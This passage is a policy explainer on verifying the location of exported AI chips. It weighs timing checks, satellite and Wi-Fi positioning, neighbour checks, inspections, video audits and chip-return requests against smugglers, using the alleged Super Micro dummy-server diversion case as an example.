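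The checker still needs a record for every chip, because differences within a site can be very informative. If 800 chips reply in 3 milliseconds and the other 200 take 28, the shared route can't explain the gap. The 200 could be in another building behind a slower connection, or in another country with a server forwarding their replies. The gap is worth asking the operator about even if the checker would normally ignore a 28-millisecond reply.

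Some chips at compliant sites will stop replying because they have broken down. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of the GPUs each year. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year, and one with 10,000 would lose nearly one a week. Flagging a site whenever a chip stopped replying would therefore flag every large compliant site. But breakdowns at this rate couldn't explain 200 missing chips out of 1,000.

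The rate comes from one centre, where it amounts to about five GPUs a year, so rates at other sites may differ. Owners could report the old and new serial numbers for each replacement, so that broken chips would not be listed as missing.

### Storage and air-gapped sites

Chips in storage can't respond to location checks, and very large numbers can be in storage at once. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Beijing had let in some H200s but hadn't approved large-scale imports. The stockpile was about six times the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covered that month.

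Treating every silent chip as suspicious would have produced 600,000 flags from this one stockpile. Ignoring silent chips would be just as bad, because smugglers usually divert chips before anyone installs them. A sensible compromise is to record such chips as "in storage", with an address and an expected installation date. The checker would follow up if that date passed without a reply. Inspectors could count the crates in the meantime, but until they visited, the record would depend on honest reporting.

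Air-gapped data centres need a similar category, but theirs would not end at an installation date. The Chip Security Act would let these sites rely on periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

Exempting offline sites with no other check would be the easiest way around a timing check, because a smuggler could declare a site air-gapped and never have to produce a fast reply. Declaring a site offline should therefore lead to an early visit at short notice, even if nothing else about the site looks wrong.

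### How to reduce false alarms

A *baseline* is a record of how long replies from a site normally take. It helps with permanent detours, because the checker can see that a site is no slower than it was last month. IAPS suggests looking for sudden changes in either direction, which might mean someone has moved the chips, but notes that a new internet connection or a change in global routes could also cause them.

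If a smuggler diverts chips in transit and first switches them on in Shenzhen, the first baseline will record the delay from Shenzhen as normal. Later checks will find no change, so they will miss the diversion. Someone should confirm by another method that the chips are at their declared site when the first readings are taken.

*Reference servers* can show whether a delay affects the whole area. If a data centre in Taipei replies slowly and a university server nearby is also slow that evening, the network is probably at fault. That is a reason to wait before flagging the site, but not to clear it. The checker also shouldn't subtract the university server's delay and draw a smaller circle around the landmark, because the owner of a distant chip might have a faster line than the university.

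*Closer landmarks* can clear false flags caused by network detours. For a permanent detour, the best solution is often a landmark in the same city with a direct connection to the operator's internet provider. If four new landmarks cleared 30 of the 40 sites with detours in the example, they would cost about $3,300 a year per cleared site, based on the $25,000 a year per landmark that Transformer cites. That would leave 9 true flags and 10 false ones, so nearly half of the investigations would find diversion.

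To guard against wrong landmark positions, a checker could copy two precautions from Izhikevich and colleagues: a 100 km margin for position errors and a two-operator rule. Without the margin, they would have flagged an average of 26 more probes a month, and without the rule, 43 more. But a 100 km margin would also hide a move from Gdansk to Kaliningrad, so landmarks near borders need accurately surveyed positions instead.

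Some honest sites will still fail, so the checker needs other evidence before imposing a penalty. If the outline's secondary checks don't explain the result, the checker could ask the operator about recent changes, such as a new firewall, before sending an inspector. A false alarm resolved this way harms the operator far less than one that blocks its next shipment of chips.

### Could this work for millions of chips?

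Joseph Hoefer argued in Tech Policy Press in 2025 that tracking chips "is simply not feasible at scale". He predicted that responsible companies would spend time and money on unproven systems and on reporting false positives, while smugglers continued to hide behind resellers and complicated financing.

The number of messages isn't a serious obstacle. If a million chips each answered 20 pings a day, the network would handle about 230 pings a second, and even ten times that would be a modest load for a few dozen servers. Following up the failures is much harder. A system that flagged every failed daily reading would overwhelm investigators even with 1,000 sites, so Hoefer's objection is correct for such a system.

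This objection is weaker against a system that groups chips by site, waits several days and adds landmarks where honest sites keep failing. The number of investigations would then depend on the number of sites with unexplained problems, and a million chips might lead to only a few dozen investigations. Operators could also fix many problems permanently, for example by changing a firewall setting.

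Hoefer is right that honest companies would bear much of the burden. In the original example, about 50 of the 59 sites questioned have done nothing wrong. Better landmarks wouldn't help with warehouses and air-gapped sites, because someone has to visit them, and that work grows with the number of places where chips can be kept offline.

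## What other ways are there to locate a chip?

Timing usually locates a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. An inspector can find the exact rack it is in, and a satellite receiver can give its position to within metres. But most of the more precise methods depend on signals, labels or pictures that a dishonest owner can fake, or on someone travelling to the site. Some of them, unlike timing, work on chips that are switched off.

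### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Each signal gives an apparent distance:

apparent distance = true distance + c × b

Here c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error, which is the same for every satellite. Four signals are enough to solve for the receiver's three coordinates and b. IAPS puts the precision at about 3 to 100 metres in most cases. Voltgrid News reports that CSET's best figure for timing is about 32 km, which is hundreds of times coarser.

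AI chips have no satellite antenna and, according to Transformer, GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls. An operator could put an antenna on the roof and run a cable to a receiver beside the chip, but the operator would then control everything that reached the receiver.

Faking GPS is also cheap, costing as little as $200 according to IAPS. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a forger can generate signals that match any position. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, makes this harder by broadcasting a code with its navigation data and releasing the key for checking that code about half a minute later. A forger can't produce a valid code before the key is public, and a receiver rejects codes that arrive too late.

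A smuggler could get around this by forwarding genuine signals. Suppose an antenna in Kuala Lumpur picks up Galileo's signals and the smuggler sends a recording over the internet to a receiver in Shenzhen. If every signal arrives 20 milliseconds late, every apparent distance grows by the same amount. The receiver treats the increase as part of b, its clock error, and calculates the position of the antenna in Kuala Lumpur. The codes are genuine and arrive well within the half-minute limit. To detect the delay, the receiver would need a separate clock, accurate to a few milliseconds, that the owner couldn't adjust.

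Battery-powered trackers hidden in shipments can follow chips in transit. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that US authorities hid some in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers and others inside the servers themselves. These trackers work only until smugglers find them, and smugglers would know to search if every shipment had one. A tracker in the packaging also becomes useless once someone changes the box.

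### Mobile networks, Wi-Fi and internet addresses

A device can also report which phone masts or Wi-Fi routers are in range, and a verifier can look these up on a map. IAPS puts the precision at about 50 to 500 metres in most cities. The chip would typically need an antenna, and someone would have to keep the map up to date. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that Google's map of Wi-Fi hotspots, made several years ago, is now "quite obsolete".

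Wi-Fi routers broadcast their names openly, so a smuggler could record the names around a site in Malaysia and broadcast the same ones in Shenzhen. IAPS thinks satellite and radio methods are probably good enough for companies that are very worried about being caught, such as closely supervised multinationals, but not for owners with a stronger motive to cheat.

Looking up an internet address needs no new equipment, but a proxy is enough to fool it. A lookup can still help explain an inconclusive timing result or catch a careless owner. APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) notes that forgery or network manipulation can affect several common ways of locating a device, so agreement between two of them isn't strong evidence if the owner could have faked both.

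### Chips that check on their neighbours

Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, told *Semiconductor Engineering* about a different approach. Systems sold together regularly ping each other, and if someone moves one away, the others detect its absence. "You don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together," he said.

Checking whether a chip still has the same neighbours could catch an operator who sold 200 of 1,000 chips, and it is less intrusive than reporting the chip's position. It wouldn't catch an operator who moved all 1,000 together. It also can't detect chips diverted to China in transit, because they would already be there when their neighbours were first recorded.

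An owner could also try to forward the pings between a missing chip and its old neighbours, but timing the pings would make this much harder. If a round trip between two chips took 10 microseconds, they could be at most 1 km apart in ordinary fibre, or 1.5 km at the speed of light in vacuum. Existing attestation is far too slow to fit in that time, so the chips would need to sign after the timed exchange, as in distance bounding.

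Neighbour checks would be most useful alongside a method that locates the group. An inspector could confirm that a group of chips was in Johor, and daily neighbour checks could then show that the chips were still together. The inspector would need to return only to check that nobody had moved the whole group.

### On-site inspection and the dummy servers

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection would work:

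1. The company sends in its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors.
2. The inspectors check those people's credentials when they arrive.
3. They count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with BIS's records.
4. They photograph the equipment and file a report on anything missing.

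Even without a full list, an inspector can notice that a building is too small to hold the number of chips a company claims to have there. But Tao Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that in-person inspections "don't really happen".

The Super Micro case shows why seeing the equipment isn't enough. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly used a logistics firm to repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

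The indictment alleges that the defendants then put thousands of dummies, nonworking physical replicas, where the real servers were supposed to be. The manufacturer's auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes.

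*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, who was accused of preparing the dummies, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors haven't charged the company, which says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

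Boxes and serial numbers don't prove that there is a working chip inside. Avellar and Grunewald recommend looking for signs of tampering and checking that the equipment works. They suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then requesting a signed reply from a powered-on chip. An inspector doesn't need to test every server. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, testing five at random would miss the fraud only about 3 per cent of the time.

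The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks before the test. Otherwise a dummy with a cheap computer inside could forward the challenge to the real chip in China and display its reply. The delay would be too short for a person to notice.

### Live and recorded video

Auditors can inspect chips by video instead of travelling to the site. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions, one with fixed cameras that watch the racks and another in which staff carry a camera around while an auditor tells them where to go.

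Arms inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and a United Nations commission used remote-controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that sign their footage with a key held in hardware, with each camera in view of another. Laser scanners could also monitor the area around the racks, so that faking the video would not be enough to cheat.

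In a video walkthrough, the auditor asks for things that nobody could have filmed in advance, such as holding up a new code or opening a particular rack. The code makes old recordings useless, just as the random number in a timed challenge makes old replies useless. But it won't stop software that can alter the picture in real time, and AI can now generate a convincing live feed.

Even genuine footage may not show where the building is. A smuggler could give a video tour of a real data centre in Shenzhen and say it was in Johor. Avellar and Grunewald want the camera to attach its location to the footage, but the owner can fake that location if it comes from satellite positioning. They also couldn't confirm that the commercial camera they considered suitable records its location. It would be safer to film the outside of the building and the racks in one continuous shot, or to have landmarks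 time the camera's replies.

Dummy servers could also pass a quick video tour, since they allegedly looked real enough to show inspectors in person. But surveillance cameras at the warehouse recorded people preparing the dummies, which suggests that continuous footage can reveal more than a scheduled call.

### Asking for a chip back

In a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number from a register and tell the owner to send in that chip within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest delivery to a US embassy, consulate or trade office by an established courier such as DHL, which would make it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place. Staff there would check the chip and return it. They would need training and secure storage, because an owner might put the right serial number on the wrong chip. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few high-risk countries,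 such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Data centres already remove broken chips. The replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year comes from *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which followed GPUs on one US system for two and a half years. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that returning chips would add only a small fraction to this work, and that BIS could lend owners replacements while their chips are away.

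Removing the chips that BIS requests would add little work if it requests few. In a fleet of a million, 1,000 requests a year would be less than a quarter of the roughly 4,500 ordinary replacements. But a site with 1,000 chips would then get only about one request a year. If 200 of its chips were missing, that request would have a 20 per cent chance of naming one of them. Ten requests would raise the chance of naming at least one missing chip to about 89 per cent, but the site would have to remove three times as many chips as usual that year.

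Even the short deadline might leave time to fly a single chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, a flight of about four hours, but not to remove 50 chips from servers already in use and fly them back.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of mail-in inspections as "high", but CSET ranks them below timing. CSET's caution seems right when a site is only occasionally asked to mail in one chip. Asking a suspicious site for many chips at once would be a much better test.

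### How the methods compare

The ratings for deception, cost and intrusiveness in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has tested all the methods against the same smuggler.

| Method | Precision | Resistance to deception | Cost per repeat | Intrusiveness | Works on chips that are switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually tens to hundreds of km | High if the key is secure and the bound is physical | Very low | Low | No |
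| Satellite positioning | 3–100 m | Low | Very low | Medium; reveals the exact site | Only with a separately powered receiver |
| Mobile network or Wi-Fi | 50–500 m in cities | Low | Very low | Medium; reveals the exact site | Only with a separately powered device |
| Internet-address lookup | City or country at best | Very low | Very low | Low | No |
| Neighbour checks | Shows that chips are together, not where | Untested; fails if the whole group moves | Very low | Low | No |
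| On-site inspection | Exact rack | High if inspectors test the chips | High | High | Yes, but inspectors must turn on a sample |
| Video | Exact rack, if the building's location is certain | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes, but a dummy may pass |
| Return request | Within one or two days' travel of the delivery point | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes |

Timing is the least precise of the methods that give a position, apart from some address lookups. This matters little when checking whether a chip reported in Johor is actually in China, because the two are far apart, but it matters a lot for a chip reported in Gdansk, which is close to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. However, timing is the only cheap remote method in the table that both gives a location and physically limits what an owner can fake. On-site inspection is better in almost every way except cost and intrusiveness, which is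 why most proposals use it sparingly.

### Combining the methods

Avellar and Grunewald propose using timing continuously, video occasionally, and on-site inspections for high-risk exports or suspicious results. CSET's cost study likewise recommends adding only "small numbers" of inspections to a timing system. AI Frontiers similarly argues for timing as an early signal that would help BIS target its enforcement.

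In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, ten had diverted chips, and three days of repeated timing checks flagged nine of them along with 40 honest sites. Visiting all 49 would find nine cases of diversion. Suppose auditors first hold a video walkthrough at each flagged site, and they clear 36 of the honest sites but are also fooled by one smuggler. Inspectors would then have to visit only 12 sites instead of 49, and they would find eight of the nine cases.

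The timing check also missed one diverted site. If inspectors visited 20 of the 951 unflagged sites at random, they would have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Random visits are still worthwhile because they deter owners who have learned to pass the timing check and can show whether it misses many diverted sites. But most of the spare visits should go to warehouses, air-gapped sites and other places where the check gives no reading.

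Adding a second method helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weakness. If two independent checks each miss 20 per cent of smugglers, only 4 per cent get past both. But a smuggler who extracts a chip's key and puts it in a cheap computer inside a dummy server could pass both the timing check and the inspector's request for a signature. To catch the dummy, the inspector could also ask for a large calculation that only a real AI chip could finish quickly. Using only Nvidia's software and Nvidia's own site visits would create another shared weakness, because both checks would rely on one company.

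As Rehman points out, any one of the methods the Chip Security Act permits would be enough on its own. The Commerce Department would choose which, so its rules would largely determine whether timing and inspections are used together.

None of these methods can find an undeclared site unless the site leaves a trace elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of the IAEA, which relied heavily on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme before the early 1990s. It later began to draw on a much broader range of information about each country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The layers are meant to check how countries use AI chips, which is a much broader task than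 locating them. But a warehouse worker who reports a delivery of dummy servers could expose a smuggling ring whose chips no landmark would time.
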